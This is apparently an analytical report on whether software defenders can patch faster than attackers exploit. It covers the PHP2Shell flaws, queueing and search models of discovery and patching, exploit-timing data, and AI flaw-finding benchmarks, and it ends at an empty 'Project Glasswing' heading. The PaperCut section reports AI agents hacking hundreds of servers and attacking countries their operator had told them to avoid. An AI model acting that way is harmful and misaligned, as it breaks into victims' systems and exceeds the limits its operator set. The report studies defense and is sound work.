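# When defenders can patch faster than attackers exploit: software, biosecurity, infrastructure and information

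## What it takes to fix a weakness before it is attacked

In computer security, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner does not want. An *exploit* is a working method, often a program, for using a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the system that removes the vulnerability. Attackers and defenders often learn of a vulnerability at about the same time, and a machine's safety then depends largely on whether the patch reaches it before an exploit does.

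Systems other than software have weaknesses too. A population may have no immunity to a virus, and most people will trust a familiar voice on the telephone. It is much less clear that anyone can fix these weaknesses, or fix them in time. This matters more now that AI models find software flaws by the thousand and may come to help attackers in other fields.

### One flaw, from its creation to the last patch

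PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind some 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, which security researchers call PHP2Shell, that let an outsider with no password run their own code on a web server. Both are "use-after-free" errors, in which the program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it. An attacker who fills that memory before the program uses it again can gain some control over the program. *Reputation Radar #17* (Reput.io Team, 2026) reports that the flaws affect every PHP version since 5.4, which makes them more than a decade old.

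The *exposure window* is the time during which someone can attack a vulnerability on a given system. It opens when a programmer creates the flaw and closes when the fix is in place on that machine. To close it, defenders must complete a *repair chain* in which they find the flaw, write a fix, check it, deliver it and install it. Attackers have a parallel chain. They learn of the flaw, build an exploit, adapt it to the versions their targets run, look for machines that still have the flaw, and attack. Defenders have to finish their chain on every machine, while a single good exploit works against every machine that is still unpatched.

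The two PHP2Shell flaws took years to find, and then several groups found them. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a statement by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, that an outside audit found one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody knew then how to turn it into an attack. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits with help from AI models, and Calif reported the flaws on August 11. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws in their own audits.

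Writing the fix had meanwhile stalled. PHP's security team decides by consensus, and each option worried somebody. One change might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and another would need matching changes in many third-party extensions. Writing the fix and checking it therefore overlapped. The team was small, its members feared shipping the wrong choice, and without a known attack they had no strong reason to hurry. The fix became the foundation's top security priority only after August 11.

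Releasing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the new program with the old one and work back to the weakness. Security researchers handle this through *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the maintainer privately, they agree on a publication date, and everyone who knows keeps the flaw secret until then under an *embargo*. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's account of using its own AI models to search critical software for flaws, gives the customary timetable, under which the finder publishes 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives users time to update before attackers have the details. Without the deadline, a maintainer with few staff and an awkward trade-off could put the fix off indefinitely. The timetable depends on maintainers being able to keep up with reports, but several told Anthropic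 that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

The PHP Foundation publicly released its fix 71 days after Calif reported the vulnerability. Before then, it privately gave the patch to large web hosts and to distributors, the firms that package PHP for others, so that they could protect their customers by the time of the release. The embargo largely held until two days before the release, when rumors appeared on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The foundation moved the release up by a day but could go no faster because it was still packaging the fix. According to the foundation, the distributor Chainguard broke the embargo early on release day by publishing software that already contained the fix, which let attackers study it while everyone else waited.

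At least one attacker knew of the flaw before then. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers, which it runs to attract attacks, recorded a first attempt on October 17. A vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists is a *zero-day*, so named because defenders have had zero days to respond. A few insiders already had the patch by then, but for nearly every owner of a PHP server the flaw was still a zero-day. The *time to exploit*, counted in days from a patch's release to the first known attack, was minus four. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether the early attempts would have worked on a real system.

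Once the patch was out, PHP2Shell became an *n-day*, a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but still leaves unpatched systems exposed. New exploits appeared within hours. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the end of the day. Many of these attempts were probably just probes for servers worth attacking.

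The last step, installing the patch, fell to individual owners. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many of them spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update, and how to confirm they had it. Twelve hours after disclosure, the security firm Qualys estimated that owners had patched about 0.13% of installations. Versions 8.1 and older receive no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, and Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never get one. Machines without a fix stay exposed until somebody moves them to a newer version or switches them off.

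An owner who cannot patch can still use a *compensating control*, a measure that blocks or limits an attack without removing the vulnerability. One kind is a filter in front of the server that rejects requests shaped like the attack. CrowdSec, the security company that published *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), had such a filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix came out, and markets it as a "virtual patch". Despite the name, the filter leaves the flaw in place, and an attacker who finds a request its designers did not anticipate can still exploit it.

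It is hard to judge how well the defenders did overall. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the embargo probably prevented a wave of break-ins, but also that the defenders were lucky because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Both may be true, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation on October 26. Two days later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls.

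### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of international relations use the term *offense-defense balance* for the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks", a phrase that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) takes from earlier work. The balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to defend against it, and it always depends on the target, the goal and the actors, as PHP2Shell shows. A day after the release, the security company Defiant had not seen one confirmed compromise among the more than 5 million WordPress sites behind its filter, yet within a week attackers were inside those 24 firewalls. The goal matters because an intruder who wants a foothold anywhere can choose among millions of unpatched servers, while one who wants a particular well-run bank may find nothing open. As for the actors,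 publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a published finding but not to have made it themselves. The team that was already attacking on October 17 had little to learn from the announcement four days later.

### When knowledge of a weakness helps the defender

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to know whether publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. Their question came out of the debate over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also borrowed from that field, arguing that attackers would build such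 models anyway and that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when such arguments are sound.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, which they call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might discover it themselves or hear of it from one another. Researchers often argue that another group would soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't count this, since everyone in a field could use the same excuse. A researcher should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. How much attackers can do with the knowledge also matters. Ready-made exploit code takes almost no skill to use, whereas a scientific finding may be useless without a laboratory and years of training.

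A warning helps defenders only if they did not already know about the weakness and can act on it. Their ability to act depends on how many people will work on a solution and whether an effective one exists. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be "baked into the fundamentals of the system", in which case knowing about it does not help much. Any solution then has to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish *centralization*, which is whether the change can be imposed from one place or requires a large population to act, from the ease of *adoption*. Updating a program is easy, but replacing hardware or changing social arrangements usually is not.

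Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so an attacker may well have found the same one already, and keeping it secret gives little protection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore conclude that disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the maintainer has had time to prepare a patch.

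PHP2Shell supports the part of Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about attackers. Several teams found the same flaws within months, and someone outside the embargo also had them, by theft or by discovery. AI has probably strengthened this part of the argument since 2020, because it makes flaws easier for everyone to find. It has also made published knowledge easier to use. Wiz, in its account of PHP2Shell, wrote that adapting an exploit to each build of PHP used to be an obstacle and no longer is. The part about defenders holds up less well, though Shevlane and Dafoe claimed only that it is "often" true. PHP is ordinary software, yet its fix stalled over fears of breaking things and will never reach perhaps half of the machines that need it.

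Shevlane and Dafoe warn that publishing a weakness does not help defenders in every field as it does in software. Publishing how to make a virus like HIV, which has no vaccine, would give defenders almost nothing they could use. Published research on enriching uranium would have helped countries build bombs in the 1960s, but a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone design a bunker. Their physical examples are drones, for which a defense is missing, and master-keyed locks, which someone must visit every building to fix. They argue that social systems are harder still to fix, because the "vulnerability" may be an ordinary and useful way of living together. They therefore expected publishing AI research to favor defense less than publishing software flaws does, because AI systems take on roles that people normally fill and their misuse tends to exploit human habits.

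This argument rests on well-chosen examples, not measurements, and the paper calls its analysis preliminary. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) nonetheless finds the same pattern in AI models. It accepts that openness has mostly helped the defenders of traditional software, but expects the balance to tip toward attackers for highly capable models that anyone can download. This is partly because fixes are harder to make, and partly because the developer cannot make anyone install them, while someone who wants to misuse a model has every reason to keep the flawed version.

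### Patches outside software

For comparisons across fields, "patch" can mean any change that permanently blocks a particular attack. A vaccine that gives lifelong immunity to one virus qualifies because it changes the target (the person's immune system) and keeps working without further effort. Quarantine counts as a compensating control instead, because its protection ends when the quarantine does.

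Shevlane and Dafoe's example of a social weakness is a borderline case. Criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, relying on people's tendency to take a voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. A company could respond by requiring staff to confirm every payment order by calling back on a known number. If the payment system refuses to release money until someone records the callback, the rule blocks that particular fraud and counts as a patch. If the rule exists only in a staff handbook, it works only when people follow it, and a caller who sounds like an angry boss may well make them forget. Either way, the change is limited to that company. People elsewhere still trust voices, and nobody is in a position to change that habit for all of them.

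Three features of software may explain why its defenders can sometimes be so quick. *Central control of the fix* means that one party can change all or most copies of a vulnerable system without each owner acting. A large web host could do this for its customers' PHP servers, but the PHP Foundation could not do it for the world's. *Automatable migration* means moving many systems from an unsafe component to a safe one automatically, with little human work on each. Owners of PHP 8.1 and older need this because no official patch is coming, and the newer versions they must move to may not run their old code. A *verifiable fix* is one whose correctness people can check easily and reliably before they install it. Central control is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe call centralization, and automatable migration is related to what they call ease of adoption. They don't treat verification separately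 and largely assume that a software patch works. The PHP team could not assume this, and spent months unable to choose between fixes for fear of what each might break.

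## The race as a model, and what the measurements say

PHP2Shell was a single race between defenders and attackers. To draw more general conclusions, researchers can model the race to find which speeds decide it, or measure how fast each side moved across many real flaws. New work of both kinds appeared in 2026.

### Flaws waiting in line

A system's *attack surface* is all the points at which someone can attack it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the attack surface as a queue of flaws waiting to be patched. While a flaw waits, attackers gather around it.

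New flaws arrive at random, at an average rate γ. Defenders discover each one at a rate δ, so discovery takes 1/δ weeks on average if the rates are per week. The flaw then joins a queue, and defenders patch flaws one at a time, in the order they found them, at a rate μ. A flaw's lifetime is the time to discover it, plus its wait in the queue, plus the time to patch it.

For a queue of this kind, a standard result gives the average time from joining the line to the finished patch as 1/(μ−γ), so the time depends only on spare capacity. A team that can patch ten flaws a week and receives five takes an average of about a day and a half per flaw, including waiting. If nine arrive each week, the average rises to a full week. If ten arrive, the line grows without limit.

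Attackers find the flaw independently at a rate λ₀ (lambda-zero). Each active attacker draws in others at a rate λ, attacks at a rate θ (theta), and leaves after one attack. The net growth rate, κ (kappa), is λ − θ. When κ is positive, the expected number of attackers eventually grows in proportion to e^(κt), where t is time.

Cosandal and colleagues find that the average number of attacks a flaw suffers before its patch is finite only if both δ and μ−γ are larger than κ, because some flaws last much longer than others. The share of flaws still undiscovered after t weeks shrinks as e^(−δt), while the number of attackers exploiting each one grows as e^(κt). If κ is at least as large as δ, the number of attackers grows at least as fast as such flaws become rare, and a few very old flaws push the average up without limit. Flaws waiting to be patched have the same effect if κ is at least as large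 as μ−γ. Defenders therefore can't make up for slow discovery with fast patching, or the reverse.

### A worked example

Averaging over all possible lifetimes gives this formula for the expected number of attacks on one flaw:

(θλ₀ / κ) × [ (g − 1)/κ − 1/δ − 1/(μ−γ) ], where g = δ(μ−γ) / [ (δ−κ)(μ−γ−κ) ]

Here g is the average factor by which something growing at rate κ increases over a flaw's lifetime, and the two fractions after g add up to the average lifetime.

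Suppose that δ and μ−γ are both 0.5 per week. Discovery then takes two weeks on average and the patching queue another two, so the mean lifetime is four weeks. If κ is 0.2, g is 0.25 / (0.3 × 0.3), or 2.78. Subtracting 1 and dividing by κ gives 8.89. Subtracting the four-week lifetime and dividing by κ again gives an expected number of 24.4. If κ is 0.4, g is 25 and the expected number is 140. If κ is 0.5, the denominator of g is zero and the expected number is infinite.

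These results still need to be multiplied by θλ₀. One of the paper's simulations uses θ = 0.2 and λ₀ = 0.5, a product of 0.1. With those values, the average flaw suffers about 2.4 attacks in the first case and 14 in the second.

The average flaw lasts four weeks in all three cases, so a defender who tracked only the average time to patch would see no difference. The number of attacks also climbs very steeply near the limit. The formula gives 480 at a κ of 0.45 and 10,400 at 0.49, so a small increase in attackers can put a system that looks safe in serious trouble.

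### Dividing the budget

Cosandal and colleagues prove that a defender with a fixed budget for discovery and patching does best to spend enough on patching to keep up with new flaws, then split the rest evenly between discovery and spare patching capacity, μ−γ. In their example, the budget is 0.7 and flaws arrive at a rate of 0.3. Keeping up takes 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 is split evenly, so patching gets 0.5 in total and discovery gets 0.2.

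When two random delays occur one after the other and their rates must add up to a fixed total, equal rates minimize the chance that the combined delay exceeds any given length. The proof rests on this fact, so the result holds for any pattern of attacker behavior that doesn't depend on how long the flaw will last. In the example above, rates of 0.5 and 0.5 gave an average lifetime of four weeks, whereas 0.8 and 0.2 give more than six. With κ at 0.1, the even split leads to about 16 attacks per flaw and the uneven one to about 66, again before multiplying by θλ₀.

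The model's weak point is its assumption that a unit of discovery costs the same as a unit of patching. If AI makes discovery cheap while patching still takes staff time, splitting the budget evenly between them is no longer best. Letting either stage fall behind the attackers would still be a mistake.

### Equal help for both sides

Cosandal and colleagues claim that AI can make defenders worse off even when it helps both sides equally. The result in their example depends on which rates AI changes. For attackers, AI doubles λ, the rate at which each attacker draws in others, and λ₀, the rate at which attackers find the flaw independently. For defenders, it doubles the discovery rate δ and the patching rate μ. To isolate the effect of AI on these four rates, they hold fixed the rate γ at which new flaws arrive and the rate θ at which each attacker attacks and leaves.

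Before AI, λ is 0.4 and θ is 0.25, which makes κ 0.15. Doubling λ with θ fixed raises κ to 0.55, nearly four times its earlier value. Discovery only doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, and falls behind. Patching does very well, because γ is also fixed and spare capacity grows sixfold, but defenders can't patch flaws nobody has discovered. The table gives the paper's two scenarios and two more calculated by putting other values into its formula.

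| Rates that double | κ | δ | μ−γ | Expected attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| λ, λ₀, δ and μ (the paper's example) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | infinite |
| The same four, and θ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All six, including γ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

If attackers also act twice as fast, defenders end up much better off than before. If every rate doubles, the race runs at double speed and each flaw is attacked as many times as before, although twice as many flaws arrive each week. The paper's example shows that equal help *can* hurt defenders, but not that this is likely, because its rates are assumed, not estimated from data. The simulations, with at least a million flaws each, check only the algebra.

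### Where the model departs from real attacks

The third row of the table, in which faster attackers do less harm, looks wrong. It results from the assumption that an attacker leaves after one attack, but someone with a working exploit usually has good reason to use it again. If attackers never left, κ would equal λ, which is 0.4 in the paper's starting scenario. That is more than either defensive rate, and the expected number of attacks would be infinite even before AI had any effect. The alarming result and the reassuring one both depend on the one-attack assumption, which few real attackers fit.

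Unlimited growth is also doubtful, since the number of attackers and targets is finite. Cosandal and colleagues give a second version of the model in which a flaw attracts fewer new attackers as time passes, so the expected number of attacks is always finite and the sharp threshold disappears.

A harder problem is that the model treats a finished patch as the end of the danger. With PHP2Shell, attacks multiplied after the patch came out. A more realistic model would separate writing fixes from installing them, which takes much longer, and would include a jump in attackers between the two. It would also let attackers respond to what defenders do, whereas in this model neither side affects the other.

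The formulas also describe a system that has settled down, so they don't show what happens when discovery suddenly improves. In the paper's starting scenario, there are on average 3.2 undiscovered flaws (γ divided by δ). If δ doubles overnight, those flaws initially reach the patching line at 1.6 per unit of time, twice the usual rate and more than the team's capacity of 1. Unless patching also sped up, the team would fall behind until the old stock ran down. How long that takes depends on how many undiscovered flaws there are, which nobody knows in practice.

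Despite these objections, the slower defensive stage still sets the limit, and averages are a poor guide to how close a system is to it. Most of the measurements are averages, so they have this weakness.

### Attacks that come before the patch

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports each year on the break-ins it investigates. The latest report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, meaning that the first known attack came on average a week before the patch. The mean had been 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 44 in 2020 and early 2021, and 32 in 2021 and 2022, according to the security company Duo. It then fell to five days in 2023 and −1 in 2024.

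Kutscher concludes that attackers are "routinely" exploiting flaws before a patch exists. That may well be true, but the mean alone can't establish it, and Kutscher gives neither the number of flaws for 2025 nor the spread of their exploit times. If attackers exploited nine flaws one day after the patch and a tenth 79 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, yet nine of the ten flaws would have had a patch before the first attack. The mean can also be positive when most flaws were exploited before a patch. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives a mean of plus five days, although 70% of the 138 exploited flaws that year were zero-days. Some of the dates behind that figure were estimates, because companies often disclose only the month or quarter of a first attack.

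Google's count of zero-days doesn't explain the decline. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and warn that they can count only those that somebody detected and disclosed. If the number is stable, the mean may be falling because attackers use zero-days for longer before anyone notices, or because they exploit n-days sooner. A single long campaign can also shift the mean a lot. Criminals were attacking a flaw in Oracle's business software by August 9, 2025, weeks before its patch, with suspicious signs a month earlier.

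The mean time to exploit covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't measure how long an ordinary flaw stays safe. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That growth is worrying, though part of it could come from better detection.

A faster patch comes too late for the victims of a zero-day attack. Only earlier discovery, a compensating control or keeping the system off the internet could have helped them. But a negative time to exploit reflects only the date of the first attack. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days, and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, from Help Net Security, describes later waves of attacks on two of them. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch and three more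 afterwards. Several espionage groups also attacked an SAP product after its patch was released. Owners who patched promptly were safe from these later attacks.

### How long owners take

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers the other side of the race. It draws on data from almost a hundred contributors and includes more than 31,000 incidents, more than 22,000 of them confirmed data breaches, mostly from the year to October 2025. Attackers had used a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches where the way in was known, up from 20% a year earlier. Vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials, now at 13%, for the first time in the report's 19 years, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes. Mandiant's share for exploits is almost the same, at 32%, but they have led its list for six years. The two companies probably see different kinds of victim.

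Verizon tracks how organizations fix the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists as known to be under attack. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop, Verizon counts that time from when an organization detects the flaw on its systems, and the 26% figure covers more than 13,000 organizations.

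Owners may have worked as fast as before and still taken longer to fix these flaws, because the median organization had 50% more of them to deal with than a year earlier. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) makes this case using more than a billion repair records, covering four years, from Qualys, the security firm that supplied them to Verizon. Qualys counts *instances*, so one flaw on a hundred machines counts a hundred times. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government list, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27% the year before. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at nine days. Organizations closed more instances than ever, but the total grew faster, from about 296 million to 527 million.

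Nine days and 43 days are compatible if most machines are patched quickly and a few stragglers delay the full fix. Some caution about the Qualys figures is warranted because the company sells tools for automated repair, the remedy Abbasi recommends, and because its totals also grow when customers connect more machines. Verizon's numbers don't fit the queue model closely either. In the model, 50% more work raises the delay from 32 days to 43 only if the team was busy about a third of the time beforehand. If it was busy half the time, the delay doubles. Real teams don't take flaws strictly in order, and they leave some open for good. Abbasi counts 9% of instances, roughly 47 million, with no near-term prospect of a fix, and the model doesn't account for these.

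The government list contains only flaws that attackers already use, so defenders may be under attack throughout the 43 days. The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary patching, which may be even slower.

### The PaperCut campaign

Verizon's data predate the AI models of 2026, and Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year AI caused breaches. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours", but the report's data show attackers using it mostly for techniques that were already common. The evidence for the second half of 2026 consists of individual cases. The best documented after PHP2Shell involves PaperCut, print-management software used by schools and companies.

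Attackers first exploited the PaperCut flaw as a zero-day. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026), from a security firm that monitors customers' machines, dates one attack to August 26. The next day, the program's maker, PaperCut (2026), told customers to block access from the internet at once and released an emergency patch at 16:10 UTC, so the time to exploit was about minus one day. Within a few days, several attackers had working exploits. The security company watchTowr saw full attacks succeed against its decoys in the early hours of August 31.

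Later that day, one attacker started from scratch. GreyNoise, which runs sensors to observe attackers, reconstructed the timeline. At 14:44 UTC the attacker downloaded PaperCut's warning and copies of the program from before and after the patch. AI agents, running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software, compared the two versions and used the differences to build exploits. They tested these, compiled lists of targets and set up a practice network. At 18:39, just under four hours later, the attacker was running code on a victim's server in Australia.

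The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By September 2 they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries, nearly half of them in education. GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*) that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks without a human. The agents also attacked victims in countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

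It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. The "four hours" are counted from when the attacker started work, almost four days after the first patch, and the attacker had searched the web for other people's exploits. GreyNoise has no comparable campaign without AI. The scale is stronger evidence of AI's effect than the first break-in, since few human crews could work through dozens of networks in an hour. Cosandal and colleagues cite this campaign as a sign that AI is speeding up attacks, but much of the speedup was in how fast one attacker moved from victim to victim. That is closest to θ, one of the two rates they hold fixed.

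All 440 servers were compromised after the first patch came out, even though the time to exploit was negative. Their owners had about four and a half days between that patch and the main campaign, so an organization that took the median 43 days, or even nine, would have been too late. Patching quickly was also difficult because the first patches broke some customers' logins, and PaperCut had to replace them twice. The third release, which also closed further routes of attack, came out eight minutes before the agents launched. PaperCut didn't finish a fully tested version until September 10.

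PaperCut made no patch for version 23 or older, which 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations that Huntress tracks were running. Their owners could still block access from the internet, as the first warning had urged, and other ordinary defenses also helped. A Cloudflare filter stopped the agents in at least one case, and the agents gained control of the whole Windows network at only 12 organizations.

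## Finding flaws and writing fixes

If PaperCut had found its flaw a year earlier and its customers had installed the fix, the AI agents would have had no way in. A defender's discovery can be worth more than an attacker's because an attacker can use a flaw only until somebody fixes it, and the fix stops every attacker from using it, including those who already knew about it.

The advantage depends on both sides finding the same flaws. If a program has a million flaws and each side finds a hundred, the defender will almost certainly fix none of the flaws the attacker found. The two sides' finds overlap when flaws are few enough to run out, or when both sides search in ways that lead them to the same ones.

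### A model of the search

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They picture a program with N flaws. An attacker searches hard enough to find A of them, defenders search hard enough to find D, and each side's finds are a random selection. If the attacker has found a flaw and the defenders have not, it counts as a zero-day for the attacker. The expected number of zero-days, S, is

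S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here min means the smaller of two numbers, since nobody can find more flaws than there are. The formula multiplies the number of flaws the attacker finds by the share that the defenders have missed. For a program with 100 flaws, it gives these results:

| Flaws the defenders find | Zero-days for an attacker who searches as hard | Zero-days for an attacker who searches twice as hard |
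|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *gap exploitation*. Once the defenders have found half the flaws, an attacker who only keeps pace with them starts to have fewer zero-days. At *saturation*, when the defenders have found every flaw, even an attacker who searches twice as hard has no zero-days.

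The attacker's work increases in the same uneven way. If a system has 100 flaws, an attacker who expects to get one zero-day needs to find about one flaw if the defenders have found ten, two if they have found 50, ten if they have found 90, and all 100 if they have found 99. The defenders' last few discoveries therefore protect the system far more than their first few.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds even if discoveries are related or searching brings diminishing returns. The assumption about new flaws matters more, because defenders get the good outcome only if they find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones. In the queue model of Cosandal and colleagues, where new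 flaws keep arriving, doubling the speed of discovery only halves the stock of undiscovered flaws, and doubling the rate of new flaws cancels that gain.

The scoring also implicitly treats a flaw as fixed once defenders have found it, an assumption that may have seemed harmless in 2019.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Older evidence suggested that defenders and attackers seldom find the same flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that, for this reason, finding and fixing flaws does little to disarm attackers. A 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at the research institute RAND supports his argument. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the study the most sophisticated analysis of the question, though not conclusive. Their own model leads to Rescorla's conclusion when both sides search little, and to a different one only when defenders search much harder than anyone did at the time.

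Overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. In the model, the two sides have on average A × D / N flaws in common. If two teams each find 50 flaws, and five of those are the same, N should be about 50 × 50 / 5, or 500. Teams with similar tools will find more of the same flaws than chance would produce, so the estimate will be too low.

Defenders benefit when attackers use similar tools, because both sides then tend to find the same flaws. Suppose that 20 of a program's 100 flaws are easy to find and 80 are hard, and that each side finds 15 of the easy ones and four of the hard ones. On average, the attacker has about 7.6 zero-days, or flaws the defender hasn't found. If each side had instead found 19 of the 100 flaws at random, the attacker would have had about 15. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, and several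 tests from 2026 provide evidence on this.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, giving each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, covering three of the six flaws, for about $61 in all. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once and Kimi K2 never did. That is modest overlap, though six flaws is a small sample.

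Models find more flaws when they scan the code repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on flaws that AI systems had already found and that have a CVE, a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Models could find most of these flaws again, but no single scan found most of them. Four scans found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws per model than one scan did, and spreading the same number of scans across different models found even more. The test supplied the files that contained the flaws, so it was easier than searching a whole program.

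The newest models overlap more in which flaws they catch and miss. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that introduced a vulnerability. The best four each found about three-quarters of the flaws, and the top three together found about nine in ten. Adding the other four agents to the top four caught only one more flaw. All eight missed the same 23, far more than independent mistakes would produce.

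A defender who scans code several times with several strong models will therefore probably find most of what an attacker with similar models would find. But in the same test, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that the older GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. An attacker who got the better model first could find many flaws in code that defenders had already searched. This is the case for giving defenders a head start with each new model, as Project Glasswing tries to do.

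Outside such tests, different searchers do find the same flaws, as they did with PHP2Shell. The security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Garrity works for VulnCheck and has audited Glasswing's public record several times.

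The number of duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November 2026, but this is not evidence of how often other people find the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise may mean that repeated scans kept hitting the same flaws, or that one flaw caused several different crashes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead takes it as a sign that other people are getting to the flaws first.

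### Whether flaws are running out

Better searching still turns up many more flaws in large programs. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduate students at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, where press reports credited Mythos with finding 479 flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes how the team found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after giving three models a more structured workflow, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. Even if those 1,000 included all 479 of Mythos's flaws, more than half were new. Each change of method turned up hundreds more flaws, so the kernel is probably still on the rising side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. The team could not write reports and propose fixes as fast as it found flaws.

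Tony Anscombe, who wrote the WeLiveSecurity article, hopes that the number of flaws being found will peak, though he admits this may be misplaced optimism. Thirty years of old software contains a large but finite number of flaws, and developers can scan new code with the same models before they release it. The code-review test gives some idea of how much that scanning could help. If review catches three in four new flaws, programmers could write four times as much code before the number getting through returned to its old level, and AI is making it much easier to write that much.

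The best sign of diminishing returns comes from curl, a data-transfer tool that other software uses on billions of devices. Its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. That month, Anthropic's scanner sent them 45 more claims. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that only five held up, all of low severity. He was disappointed enough to consider leaving the scanning program if this continued. The evidence is mixed, though, because his team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and in September the same scanner had found one that the team rated high severity.

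### Project Glasswing

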